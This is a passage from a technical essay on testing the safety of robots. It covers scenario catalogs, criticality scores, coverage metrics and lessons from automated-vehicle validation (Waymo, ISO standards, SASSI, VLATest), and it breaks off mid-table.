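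A robot tester could use the same method for any margin that shrinks gradually to a known point of harm, such as the tilt of a mug or the load on a glass relative to its limit. It wouldn't work for a rule that the robot either keeps or breaks, or for a grip that holds perfectly until it fails, because neither produces a tail of increasingly bad values.

### Simulated crashes and real ones

The Leeds study also shows that a simulator can produce crashes far more often than real traffic does. Liu, Prato and Markkula tried estimating crash rates directly from the crashes that occurred in their simulator. At the intersection with 2.67 real crashes a year, 27 crashes in five simulated hours gave a rate of 47,304 a year. At another, a single crash gave a rate of 1,752 a year, and the remaining three had no crashes. Five hours is too short to measure a rate of about one crash a year, but chance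 can't explain 27 crashes in that time.

The researchers suggest that the simulator had learned from many recorded conflicts but hardly any crashes, so its near misses could be fairly realistic even though its crashes were not. An older simulator with fixed driving rules reproduced the traffic volume well, but at every intersection its conflicts led to either a prediction of zero or an invalid fit. A simulator that matches ordinary behavior may therefore not simulate danger realistically, as Peng and colleagues also found with robots.

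*Synthetic vs. Real* (Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, 2025) compared 1,049 simulated collisions with 282 real automated-vehicle collisions that manufacturers had reported to California. The simulated collisions came from DeepScenario, a collection that search programs generated by looking for dangerous situations. The real set did not include near-crashes.

| | Real collisions | Simulated collisions |
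|---|---|---|
| Raining | 5% | 49% |
| Dark, with street lights | 33% | 50% |
| Rear-end collision | 63% | 41% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10% |
| Other types, such as with a bicycle | 4% | 0% |

Many of these differences come from the settings. DeepScenario used sunny and rainy weather about equally often and included no bicycles. The real figures depend on where and when manufacturers tested their cars. The reports don't include that information, so readers can't tell from the figures whether rain makes a crash more likely.

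Song and colleagues also compared individual simulated and real collisions and found them similar. Of the 24 distinct combinations of attributes in the simulated set, 17 had an exact match among the real collisions. But the comparison used only weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and type of collision. DeepScenario's settings allowed two kinds of weather, two kinds of lighting and, apparently, six types of collision, and the search produced all 24 possible combinations. Since the comparison ignores speed, maneuvers and the cause of the crash, two matching collisions may have little else in common. A robot tester could similarly match every simulated spill to a real one by object and room without learning whether the simulated mug slipped for a realistic reason.

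### Seven minutes of staged collisions

To check a robot score against events instead of opinions, a researcher needs recordings in which something went wrong. Plahl, Katranis and colleagues (2025), in *LiHRA*, present a dataset for developing software that monitors risk when people work near robots. It contains 4,431 laser scans, or about seven minutes of recordings. Each scan comes with the positions of the person's head, shoulders and hands and the state of the robot's joints. An actor carried out three activities, each in a safe and a dangerous version:

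| Activity | Safe version | Dangerous version |
|---|---|---|
| Handover | The robot hands over three boxes | The third handover ends in a collision |
| Polishing | The person polishes three boxes that the robot holds | The person is distracted, and the robot hits them at the third box |
| Standing nearby | The person stays out of the robot's reach | The person looks away within reach, and the robot hits them |

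Plahl and colleagues estimated the contact force by subtracting the joint torques that the robot's own movement should require from the measured torques. The handover collision produced a clear peak. The other two collisions produced less evident peaks because the robot's controller yielded on impact and the arm stopped before the force became high. Picking up a box, touching the table and intended contact with the person also produced peaks. It would therefore be hard to distinguish a collision from ordinary work with a monitor that used only the force.

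The dataset could show whether a score rises before a collision, but three collisions are weak evidence. A score that rose before all three could still have a true sensitivity of only 37%, because a score with that sensitivity would do so about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The actor also knew the collisions were coming, and the recordings contain no injuries or danger ratings. Two other datasets that Plahl and colleagues describe, CHICO and HARPER, also include wanted and unwanted contact. HARPER also tracks the robot's movements, so it could provide further cases for scores based on distance and speed.

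Injury records document real harm, but only detailed ones could validate a score. A report that an arm crushed someone's hand doesn't give the distance, speed or force in the seconds before. The researcher would need the robot's log for those seconds, and logs from uneventful work to find out how often the same score occurred without an injury. Many reports can be unusable even when reporting is mandatory, as it is for collisions in California. Song and colleagues started with 603 of the California reports but excluded 67 for limited readability and information and 254 because a person had been driving.

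Some researchers have checked manipulation scores against narrower outcomes: a reviewer's verdicts (SafeManip), visible accidents (OopsieVerse) and the breaking loads of real eggs (Park and colleagues). None of them compared a score with injuries or people's ratings of danger.

### Injury limits instead of accident counts

A developer could try to rely on physics instead of accident statistics. If experiments have shown how much force a hand can withstand, a robot that presses harder is dangerous even if no robot has yet injured anyone that way. The VVM project applied similar reasoning to cars. One of its metrics uses the predicted distance between two road users while they can still avoid a collision, then switches to the probability of injury at the predicted collision speed.

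This is a good argument for part of the problem. The risk of injury from contact is

probability of contact × probability of injury if contact occurs.

Injury experiments can supply the second factor, but not the first. In the risk metric of Huck and colleagues, measured force limits can justify scores above 1, where the robot touches the person, but not scores below 1, which rate near misses by distance alone. Researchers are also still working on the second factor. Plahl and colleagues cite initial injury experiments with stand-ins for the human hand.

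The harm from spills, fires and contamination usually depends more on where people are and what they do than on physical thresholds. Engineers can use physics to calculate how hot water must be to burn skin, but not how often a child will be standing where it lands. If a robot leaves a pan on a lit burner, the outcome depends mostly on whether someone comes back in time. Contact limits are therefore most useful for a slow arm near a worker and least useful for a household robot working alone.

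### A study that could test a manipulation score

Robot researchers have an advantage over road-safety researchers, because they can let many of the accidents happen. Nobody can crash thousands of cars to validate TTC, but eggs and cheap glasses are expendable. A study could proceed as follows:

1. Choose one kind of harm and a way to detect it, such as a cracked egg or water outside a glass.
2. Run several policies in randomly chosen scenes and record the outcome of every run. If the researchers examined only runs with high scores, they would never find the harm that the score missed.
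3. Calculate the score from the part of the run that ends one second before the harm, and up to a comparable moment in harmless runs. Otherwise a score that includes contact force would "predict" a breakage it had already measured.
4. Pair each harmful run with each harmless one and count how often the harmful run has the worse score. A useless score would manage 50%.
5. Estimate from some policies and kitchens how many near misses correspond to one accident, and use the result to predict the accidents in the others.
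6. Recreate the same scenes in simulation and compare how the accidents came about, as well as how many there were.

The researchers should also test whether a simple measure, such as the robot's speed or its rate of failed tasks, predicts broken glasses as well as the criticality score does. If it does, the more complicated score would not be worth using.

Such a study is manageable in size. With 100 accidents, researchers could estimate a sensitivity of around 80% to within eight percentage points. If the robot breaks something in one run out of 100, collecting 100 accidents takes 10,000 runs, or about a week of continuous operation at one minute per run. If it breaks something in one run out of 1,000, the study would take ten weeks, or one week with ten robots.

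Researchers would need substitutes to measure harm to people. A dummy hand with force and temperature sensors could stand in for a bystander's, and people who haven't seen the criticality scores could watch videos of the same runs and rate how dangerous they look. Researchers could then compare the ratings with the sensor readings to learn which dangers people overlook. To test for contamination, they could put a harmless fluorescent dye on the raw chicken and check the salad bowl for it afterwards.

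## Whether homes and factories can have scenario catalogs

Even a score that reliably predicted harm could only rank the tests developers give it. In automated driving, those tests usually come from a scenario catalog. To build one for robots, developers would need a description of where the robot works, data on what happens there, and a standard for acceptable behavior. Much of this already exists for factories, but very little exists for homes.

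### From road data to test cases

Developers of automated vehicles start with the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) divides these into scenery (such as lanes and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). A developer might include motorways in light rain and exclude snow. ISO distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions where the vehicle will drive. Snow will still fall on the motorway, so the vehicle has to detect that it is leaving its ODD and respond safely. ISO therefore recommends some tests outside the ODD.

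The next steps are to sort scenarios into types and find realistic ranges for their parameters. The German research project PEGASUS applied metrics to driving data, assigned the data to logical scenarios, and derived a parameter space for the tests. For example, if the recorded gaps to cars that cut in ahead range from 5 to 60 metres, the tester draws values from that range.

PEGASUS's successor, VVM, extended the method to city traffic. In *VV Methods Safety Assurance Position Paper*, Galbas, Nolte and colleagues (2024) describe a minimal set of "core scenarios" that should represent the ODD, the system's uses and its hazards. They report a formal proof that their method can produce a sufficiently complete model of the ODD, and they also check real driving for scenarios that the set lacks. This check is probably a more important safeguard than the proof, which can cover only what someone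 put into the model.

Finally, the developer turns scenarios into tests. ISO (2025) published a standard for this step, ISO 34505, in June 2025. A test case adds a test platform, steps and pass-or-fail criteria to the scenario. In the final draft, ISO also defines "prospective scenario criticality", an estimate made before the test of how dangerous the scenario is. One example is a weighted sum of the expected time to collision and the expected relative speed at impact. The two terms need opposite signs, since a short time and a high speed are both dangerous. A robot tester could follow the same procedure but would need another formula, because the time to collision falls to zero in every successful grasp.

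### A careful driver as the standard

In some scenarios nobody could avoid a collision, so "no collision" is a poor pass condition for a whole catalog. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, instead compares its system with a model of a careful human driver. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes this driver as unimpaired and watching the conflict. The model's response time comes from recordings of human drivers. Waymo runs the model with braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses the best outcome.

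To pass, the Waymo system must cause no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model in each group of scenarios. Comparing each group separately prevents good results with cars from hiding poor ones with pedestrians. Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and the system passed. The standard is fairly demanding because, in reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk when it had to respond to someone else's mistake.

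Such a comparison is informative only if good and bad drivers would get different results. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car travelling at 10 m/s, and the driver can only brake, at 7 m/s²:

| Distance to the pedestrian | Driver responds after 0.8 s | Driver responds after 1.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | Hits at 10 m/s | Hits at 10 m/s |
| 14 m | Hits at 4.0 m/s | Hits at 8.5 m/s |
| 17 m | Stops in time | Hits at 5.5 m/s |
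| 40 m | Stops in time | Stops in time |

At 5 metres, both drivers hit the pedestrian before they can brake, so the test can't show which is better. At 40 metres, the test is too easy to separate them. At 17 metres, only the slower driver hits the pedestrian, and at 14 metres, the drivers differ in how badly they injure the pedestrian. Kusano and colleagues vary the model's response time to check whether a group of scenarios can separate drivers. If the failure rate hardly changes, they add scenarios to that group.

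A robot catalog should leave out impossible tests but keep many that are easy for people, since a machine can fail where any person would succeed. Kusano and colleagues leave such failures to Waymo's other test methods, but robot developers can't set them aside so easily. In the experiment by Kanwal and colleagues, even the best of four policies failed to pick up an object in 36% of random scenes, although a person would almost never fail.

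### Factory cells

A scenario catalog suits a conventional factory cell because the robot stands in a known place, handles known parts and repeats a fixed program, while trained workers follow a set routine. EU law requires whoever builds the cell to assess its risks before putting it into service. Under ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, this assessment starts by defining the machine's limits, including its intended use, foreseeable misuse and the space it needs. These limits resemble an operational design domain (ODD), and the hazards identified in the next step can supply scenario types.

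The assessment may lack a systematic list of the ways workers depart from their routine. Huck and colleagues came close to such a list when they identified 266 feasible sequences of worker actions. But their later formal model missed the elbow accident, which shows that even a fixed cell can produce scenarios missing from its catalog.

The advantage shrinks when a factory replaces the fixed program with a policy that can handle new parts on request. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop about inspection robots with six British regulatory and assurance bodies. The challenges it lists include showing that the description of a robot's operating conditions is complete, and using a robot for tasks beyond its original safety limits. A flexible robot makes the second problem more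 likely, because a one-sentence instruction may be enough to give it a new task.

### Homes without traffic rules

Homes lack most of the ingredients that make a driving catalog possible:

| | Roads | Factory cells | Homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Standard categories for the ODD | Limits in the risk assessment | Different in every home |
| Scenario types | Conflicts between road users | Steps in a routine and departures from it | Open-ended tasks, objects and requests |
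| Data for the ranges | Crash reports, traffic recordings, fleet logs | Production and accident records | A few long studies, records of household injuries |
| Rules for people | Traffic law | Training and work instructions | Family habits |
| Standard of care | Model of an attentive driver | Trained worker, contact limits | No agreed model |

Traffic rules make other people's behavior more predictable and help a tester decide who started a conflict. Waymo's catalog covers only conflicts that someone else starts, for example by running a red light. At home, the robot often creates the danger itself by picking up a kettle or a knife. A model of human response time could help judge how quickly the robot reacts when a child runs up, but not whether it should have carried the kettle through the room.

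A careful human helper has many more options than braking and swerving, such as waiting, taking another route, asking what the person meant or refusing. Reasonable people would also disagree about when to choose each one, for example whether to hand a bread knife to a ten-year-old.

As a partial substitute, a tester could have people control the same robot remotely. If several careful operators all fail in a scene, the robot's body probably can't do the task, and the tester can remove the scene. But remote operators see through cameras and may be clumsier than someone in the room, so matching them would be a lenient standard.

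### A library, a park and an underpass

In public places, as in homes, untrained people, including children, move around the robot. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) evaluated three robots in such places between 2023 and 2025. One recommended books in a library, one picked up small litter in a park, and one swept a pedestrian underpass, but none had to hand anything to a person.

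In the first phase, the researchers and a panel of experts agreed on what to measure. In the second, they tested the robots under controlled conditions in a laboratory in Bottrop, on a synthetic lawn in Stuttgart and in a closed-off part of an underpass in Ulm. In the third, the robots worked in public in a Duisburg library, on a lawn in Munich and in the Ulm underpass.

New problems appeared in the third phase. In Munich, the robot could not pick up bottle caps embedded in the grass, and it missed litter because it steered around people. In Ulm, the sweeper spread coffee over the floor, although it had removed all ten coffee spills in the controlled test. The library robot often misunderstood a visitor. It scored 43% on a checklist for a successful conversation, up from 36% in the laboratory, but each score came from one conversation.

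The safety tests were more limited. Existing test objects represent adults' legs, so the panel designed its own for the park: a standing and a squatting five-year-old, a hiking pole, and a thin chrome pipe representing a charcoal grill's leg. A robot that fails to detect a grill could knock it over and scatter embers. The park robot's camera detected most of the objects but missed the grill leg in at least one test. The robot's certified protection relied on a bumper, not on this camera. The panel also drove the robot into force sensors and found that, in remote-controlled mode, it could move fast enough to exceed the acceptable impact force. The sweeper passed its tests, stopping for a test cylinder, at the edge of a stair, and when someone pressed the emergency button.

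The panel ended the safety tests after the second phase. Memmesheimer and colleagues say this was because the robots had not changed and safety tests in real settings were out of scope. The first reason is weak because the surroundings had changed, and the coffee shows how much that can matter. Readers also can't confirm that the robots stayed the same, because Memmesheimer and colleagues describe them as continuously developed and did not record the software versions.

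Memmesheimer and colleagues conclude that different applications should share a procedure for choosing tests rather than a fixed set of measures. This is encouraging for home catalogs because two developers could use the same method even if their robots shared few scenarios. The grill leg is an example of a useful entry because it comes from a specific setting, represents a specific danger and is easy for another team to reproduce.

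### A catalog entry for handing over a knife

A draft entry shows how much a home catalog would have to specify. The values below are illustrative guesses. The actors are the robot, an adult and, in some tests, a child. The adult asks for a knife that lies on the kitchen counter, and the robot picks it up and hands it over.

| Parameter | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Knife | Paring knife, chef's knife, bread knife | 3 |
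| Handle | Dry, wet | 2 |
| Adult's posture | Standing, sitting | 2 |
| Height of the adult's hand | 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 m | 3 |
| Speed of the reaching hand | 0.2, 0.5, 1.0, 1.6 m/s | 4 |
| Moment of taking the knife | Before the arm stops, just after, 3 s later, touches the handle but doesn't hold it | 4 |
| Adult's gaze | At the knife, elsewhere | 2 |
| Child | Absent, 2 m away, walks up during the handover | 3 |
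| Light | Bright, dim | 2 |
| Request | Names the knife, "pass me that" | 2 |

The robot passes if it meets all of these conditions:

- Whenever the knife is within 1 m of the adult, its handle points toward them.
- The blade touches nobody and stays at least 20 cm from everyone's head and torso.
- The robot lets go only after the adult has carried the knife's full weight for 0.3 seconds.
- The knife never falls.
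- If the adult doesn't take the knife within 5 seconds, or the child comes within 1 m, the robot puts the knife down out of the child's reach.
- Any contact between the robot and a person stays below the limit for that part of the body.

The tester should also record margins, such as the smallest distance between the blade and anyone's skin, so that a narrow pass counts as a near miss.

These values give 13,824 combinations, more than the number of scenarios in Waymo's whole evaluation. At 27 seconds per simulated run, the pace that Wang and colleagues reported for simpler tasks, one computer would need more than four days. Waymo limits the number of combinations by testing representative cases. If a car pulls out of a driveway, for example, it makes little difference whether the road has two lanes in that direction or five. A robot tester could similarly halve the number of combinations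 by dropping the adult's posture, if only the height of the hand matters.

Where a test starts determines which combinations are impossible to pass. Suppose the robot needs 0.3 seconds to react. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers 48 cm in that time, so if the test begins with the blade 30 cm from the hand and pointing at it, no reaction can prevent a cut. If the test begins with the knife on the counter, the robot can prevent the cut by gripping the knife so that it offers the handle. The entry should therefore begin before the grasp, so that the test includes the most important decision, which is how to grip the knife.

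Better values would have to come from recordings of people handing each other knives. Hospital records could show how people usually cut themselves, but not how often someone reaches for a knife before the other person has stopped moving.

### Making a home finite

The strongest objection to scenario catalogs for homes is that nobody could write down every situation that matters. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance*, consider it infeasible to write a comprehensive set of rare, difficult scenarios by hand for autonomous systems in general. One reason is that the parameters interact. For example, an obstacle may be dangerous only if other obstacles are in particular places.

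They propose automating the work. A language model generates scenarios from descriptions of the system and its surroundings, a second model critiques them, and simulation results guide the next scenarios. Their scenarios consist of obstacles, waypoints and goals. They also mention Scenic, a formal language for scenarios that a simulator can execute. Developers could write the knife entry in such a language and share it. These tools make it easier to add entries, but they don't show when a catalog has enough of them.

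Road traffic is open-ended too, and its scenario catalogs are useful even though they are incomplete. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which the Waymo system had to respond to another road user. Each simulation continued a real drive from the point where the test driver had taken over. The catalog did not cover 106 of the collisions (25%), and 46 of those 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unusual ways. Waymo added the missing scenarios. Incompleteness is therefore not a decisive objection to using a catalog, provided that developers keep looking for missing scenarios. But Waymo had a fleet of cars and trained drivers to help find them, and a maker of household robots would need something comparable in people's homes.

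Developers can also shrink the catalog by declaring a narrower ODD. A robot that only empties dishwashers, handles only listed types of dishes and works only in homes without small children needs far fewer scenarios. The developer could then widen the ODD, as Waymo did. For San Francisco and Phoenix, Waymo reused scenarios from its earlier service in suburban Chandler, dropped those with roundabouts and added some with light rail crossings. It also compared the places and found that crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as likely in San Francisco, so it added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd. A robot developer could compare homes with and without children in the same way.

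The weakness of this approach is that a home doesn't stay within the ODD. For example, a grandchild might visit, or someone might leave a knife among the plates. The robot must recognise such changes and stop safely, and the catalog must test whether it can. Narrowing the ODD also removes much of the appeal of a general household robot. ISO considers the ODD of a vehicle that can drive everywhere to be unlimited, and the ODD of a robot that accepts any request would be unlimited too.

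A catalog organised by the properties of objects would keep more of that generality. It could have entries for carrying something hot, pouring something corrosive or handing over something sharp, instead of separate entries for thousands of objects. Combining eight dangerous properties, six actions and five situations involving people would give 240 entries. Huang and colleagues' ontology shows that researchers can already label household objects this way.

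But the properties that make an object dangerous may differ from those that make it difficult for a robot. The grill leg was hard to detect because it was thin and shiny, but a list of hazards would probably include only the hot coals. A learned policy may also handle two equally sharp knives differently because only one was in its training data. Waymo treats different-looking vehicles as equivalent in its catalog partly because it tests its perception system separately. Perception is harder to test separately in a vision-language-action model, because the same network also chooses the movements. Until developers have similar evidence for robots, each catalog entry would need tests with several objects, including some that were not in the policy's training data.

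## How to measure coverage and what it proves

A coverage percentage is little help in deciding when to stop testing until someone has justified the catalog's list of scenarios. If the catalog has 240 entries and the tests include 180 of them, coverage is 75%. Deleting the 60 untested entries would raise it to 100% without running another test.

### Coverage of a list and completeness of the list

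A review of scenario metrics for automated driving by de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, sorts them into six types:

| Type | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether a scenario's description contains everything a tester needs to run or analyse it |
| Coverage | How much of the ODD a set of scenarios spans |
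| Criticality | How dangerous a scenario is |
| Diversity | How much the scenarios in a set differ |
| Exposure | How likely a vehicle is to meet a scenario |
| Complexity | How hard a scenario is for a driver or an automated system |

Completeness in this table mainly concerns a single description. A kitchen scenario that leaves out how full the kettle is would be incomplete, because the simulator couldn't calculate whether it spills. To define completeness for a whole set of scenario categories, de Gelder and colleagues cite Glasmacher and colleagues, who call a set complete if it adequately captures all relevant driving situations. This is a yes-or-no condition with no definition of "adequately", so a tester can calculate coverage but has to argue that the set is complete.

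Driving has lists of conflict types that developers can agree to use, but household robots have none. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) train software to label which of 95 conflict types occur in each recorded scene, so that a developer can see which ones are missing from the recordings. The types come from a large American study of everyday driving. Because that study observed human drivers, its list may omit conflicts that only automated vehicles cause.

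Some coverage metrics aren't based on a finite list. The number of kilometres driven can't be expressed as a percentage because there is no total to divide by. Another metric that the review describes estimates the total from how quickly new recordings stop adding new parameter values, but it reaches 100% only with infinite data. De Gelder and colleagues point out that even a simple percentage may be low because it counts situations that don't occur in the ODD, such as rain inside a tunnel.

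### What testers can count

Robot testers have calculated coverage over several kinds of item:

| Item | When it counts as covered | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter cell | A test uses values within the cell's ranges | The exact values |
| Pair of values | A test contains both | All other factors |
| Object position | The target object starts in that square of the table | Force, people, other objects |
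| Robot path | The robot passes through that small cube of space | Speed, force, what the robot is holding |
| Hazard | The hazard occurs in a run | How it came about |
| Safety rule | The rule starts to apply in a run | How hard the rule was to keep |

Hazard coverage differs from the other kinds of coverage because a high value is a bad result for the robot. If the tests trigger every hazard on the list, the robot can cause all of them. If they trigger none, either the robot is safe or the tests were too easy.

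### Six tests instead of 32

Suppose a robot brings things to the kitchen table, and a tester varies five factors with two values each. That gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Pairwise testing, a standard method in software engineering, requires only that every pair of values occurs together in at least one test. Six tests are enough:

| Test | Object | Handle | Light | Child | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
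| 1 | Empty mug | Dry | Bright | Absent | Names the object |
| 2 | Full kettle | Wet | Bright | Absent | "Bring me that" |
| 3 | Full kettle | Dry | Dim | Nearby | Names the object |
| 4 | Full kettle | Dry | Dim | Absent | "Bring me that" |
| 5 | Empty mug | Wet | Dim | Nearby | Names the object |
| 6 | Empty mug | Wet | Bright | Nearby | "Bring me that" |

With k factors of v values each, the number of possible N-way combinations is (k choose N) × v^N. For pairs, this is 10 × 4 = 40. The coverage of the same six tests depends heavily on N:

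| Item | On the list | In the six tests | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Pairs | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| Triples | 80 | 55 | 69% |
| Complete combinations | 32 | 6 | 19% |

One of the missing triples is a full kettle with a wet handle near a child. Test 2 can reveal a slip caused by the wet handle and the kettle's weight alone, but none of the six tests can reveal a slip that happens only when the robot also swerves to avoid a child.

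The savings grow when each factor has more values. Five factors with four values each have 1,024 combinations, and 16 tests can cover every pair of values, although they cover only a quarter of the triples. The savings are smaller with few factors, because the number of tests can't fall below the product of the two largest value counts.

Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, applied pairwise testing to the instructions for VLAs. Combining actions, objects and destinations in a simulated kitchen scene gave 234 possible instructions. Pairwise selection reduced these to 90, and the researchers removed three that were existing benchmark tasks. Of the remaining 87, 24 were feasible, and none of the four VLAs completed any of them, although they succeeded in 48–92% of runs when the researchers only reworded familiar tasks. One of the four, OpenVLA, instead carried out a task from its training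 in 17 of the 24 cases.

This is a good result for pairwise testing, which revealed a serious weakness that the benchmark results had not shown. But of the 87 instructions, 62 were infeasible and only one was labelled hazardous. A developer could report full pairwise coverage of the instructions and still know almost nothing about how the policy responds to dangerous requests. Darwish and colleagues also kept the objects in fixed positions, and they acknowledge that no finite set of tests can cover everything users might ask.

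### Situation coverage

In *Situation coverage*, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) propose listing the external situations a robot may meet, as well as the parts of its software and its written requirements. They imagine a delivery robot whose developers never thought of snow. Neither the code nor the requirements mention snow, so tests could cover all of both without putting the robot on a snowy road.

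Their worked example uses a simulated car. A junction with up to four arms can have 2⁴ − 1 = 15 shapes, counting dead ends, and the car can meet four types of road user. A tester who wants the car to meet each shape and each type at least once must cover 19 items. If the car has to meet each type at each shape, the tester must cover 60 combinations.

A tester can count a situation as covered before the run, because the map contains a lorry and a T-junction, or only after the car has met a lorry at a T-junction. Alexander and colleagues consider the second method more powerful. For a kitchen robot, this method would count "child near a hot kettle" as covered only if a child came close while the robot was carrying the kettle, not just because a child was in the room.

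One test per box is enough only if the robot behaves, or at least fails, in the same way throughout the box. Software testers call this assumption the uniformity hypothesis. Alexander and colleagues give an example in which it is false. A car that doesn't allow for a lorry's length may cut across too early, but only if the lorry arrives from a certain side at a certain moment. They admit that a tester could cover all 60 boxes without running such a case. A program that generates tests only to cover boxes is especially likely to miss it, because easy tests cover them just as well. They therefore think situation coverage may be most valuable as a check on tests chosen for other reasons.

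### A robot arm and a welder

In *SASSI*, Lesage and Alexander (2021) took their list of situations from a safety analysis. They studied a factory cell in which a robot arm carries small metal assemblies from a workbench to a spot welder and back. Their simulated version replaces the safety cage with a sensor that stops the arm when a person enters the cell.

The analysis uses a method called Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which attributes accidents to inadequate control. Analysts start with the accidents they want to prevent, map who controls what, and look for unsafe control actions. These are commands, or missing commands, that can lead to a hazard in some circumstances. The software monitored three hazards and two unsafe control actions:

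- Hazard: the arm exceeds the speed limit for its region.
- Hazard: the arm exceeds the speed limit near a person or object.
- Hazard: the arm, the assembly or the operator is involved in a collision.
- Unsafe control action: the arm moves while something obstructs the cell.
- Unsafe control action: the arm stops before it reaches its target.

Each receives a score between 0 and 1 that reflects how close it came to occurring. For the second hazard, the score is

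maximum over time of min(closeness score, speed score).

If the arm is within the distance limit (1) while its speed is halfway through the tolerance band below the speed limit (0.5), the score is 0.5, whereas a yes-or-no score would be 0. The scores then make up a fitness value:

fitness = 10 × sum of the hazard scores + 1 × sum of the scores for unsafe control actions.

The maximum is 10 × 3 + 2 = 32. Lesage and Alexander chose the weights of 10 and 1 themselves and note that a tester could adjust them for severity.

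They measured coverage in two ways. The first is the share of the five items that fully occurred in at least one run. For the second, they broke the items down into components, which are conditions such as "the operator is at the bench", and counted which combinations of true and false occurred:

N-way component coverage = combinations observed ÷ (2^N × number of ways to choose N components).

Six searches then varied the positions of the arm and the operator and switched the speed restriction on or off. Each had 1,000 runs, which took about five hours on a laptop. The genetic algorithms repeatedly mutate the best configurations found so far. The quality-diversity searches also keep the best example of each type of outcome.

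| Search | Hazards and unsafe actions | Single components | Pairs of components | Range of fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100% | 75% | 54.82% | 1–32 |
| Genetic, lowest fitness | 100% | 75% | 54.10% | 1–31 |
| Genetic, highest fitness | 100% | 75% | 54.69% | 1–32 |
| Quality-diversity | 100% | 75% | 54.82% | 1–32 |
| Quality-diversity, safety stop removed | 100% | 75% | 54.96% | 14.64–32 |
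| Quality-diversity, yes-or-no scores | 100% | 75% | 54.82% | 0–31 |

Random search did as well as the guided searches. Lesage and Alexander explain that hazards were too common in their setup to reveal differences between the methods, and they call for a comparison in a less hazardous one. The fitness values support this explanation, since only one of the six searches found a configuration that triggered no hazards. Huck and colleagues also found that guided search had little advantage where hazards were common.

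A pairwise coverage of 55% sounds as though the tests missed nearly half of what could happen, but most of the shortfall follows from the 75% in the previous column. Each component is either true or false, so 75% means that half of the components took both values and half never changed. A pair with one fixed component can show only two of its four combinations, and a pair with two fixed components only one. The highest possible pairwise coverage is then about

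(¼ × 4 + ½ × 2 + ¼ × 1) ÷ 4 = 56%.

All six searches came within about two percentage points of this limit, so more runs of the same kind would hardly have helped. The tester would have to find out why half of the components never changed and whether they could change at all.

Some combinations are physically impossible. The operator can't be at the bench and the welder at the same time, or at the welder but outside the cell. Lesage and Alexander suggest removing such combinations from the count.

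They had also expected every hazard to come with an unsafe control action, which a search could use as a warning sign. In the 6,000 configurations, many hazards occurred without one. None of the monitored unsafe actions concerned speed, so nothing warned of speed violations. In other runs, the operator collided with a stationary arm without any warning, because the analysis had not treated the operator's movements as control actions. Every search had covered 100% of the list, but the runs showed that the list was incomplete.

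The method also made the results easier to review. The quality-diversity search sorted its runs into six types of outcome. By looking at one example of each, Lesage and Alexander discovered that the arm could reach outside the cell and hit the operator.

### Visiting every square of the table

Researchers who test VLAs often report trajectory coverage. Wang and colleagues adapted the idea from automated driving for VLATest, and Kanwal and colleagues define it as

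trajectory coverage = positions where a test placed the target object ÷ all positions the robot can reach.

This version of trajectory coverage divides the table into squares and counts the squares where the object starts. Despite its name, it doesn't measure the robot's movement. Liao and colleagues report 19% higher trajectory coverage than VLATest with the same number of tests.

In VLATest, 10 random tests covered about 10% of the positions, 100 tests covered 62–66%, and 1,000 tests covered all of them. Wang and colleagues concluded that their scenes were sufficient. But placing objects at random on a grid of about 100 squares would be expected to give the same figures. For 100 tests, for example, the expected coverage is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The measure therefore depends almost entirely on the number of tests and the size of the squares. With squares half as wide, 1,000 tests would no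 longer cover the whole table.

Full coverage of the table also didn't reveal every failure. The 1,000 scenes for each task used the default lighting. When Wang and colleagues made the light brighter or dimmer and repeated the tests that the models had passed, the models failed about 39% of them. The coverage measure doesn't include lighting, grip force or the people in the room. It also omits the identity of the objects, so a mug and a knife in the same square count as the same position.

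Two refinements address part of the problem. Kanwal and colleagues also calculate the share of positions in which at least one run failed, which shows whether failures are spread out or concentrated in one area. *VoxelSBFL* (2026) divides space into small cubes and counts each cube that the robot's recorded path enters, once per run, however long the robot stays there. This would distinguish an arm that reaches over a wineglass from one that goes around it, but not a gentle grip from a crushing one if the arm follows the same path.

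### Removing what the robot cannot do

Before counting cells, a tester can remove those that the robot could never enter. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds*, did this for a simulated surgical robot that withdraws a needle from an eye. The needle has to pass through a fixed entry point, so two angles and a depth fully describe its starting position. The set of positions that satisfy this constraint is what they call the task manifold. They keep only the positions ω that the robot can also achieve:

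feasible set = {ω : the task allows ω, and some motor command produces it}.

Coverage is the share of feasible cells in which at least one test started. The full grid has 119 × 119 × 7 = 99,127 cells, but only 5,075 are feasible. If coverage were measured over the full grid, testing every feasible cell would give only about 5%. Choosing tests from the feasible set also saves effort. When Jiang and colleagues picked random points in ordinary three-dimensional space, fewer than 5% were usable, whereas every point from the feasible set was.

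They compared three ways of choosing tests from this set and sorted the failures into seven patterns. In one pattern, the needle leaves the eye correctly and then touches forbidden tissue from outside.

| Method | Runs | Cells covered | Runs that failed | Patterns found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every cell once | 5,075 | 100% | 9% | 3 of 7 |
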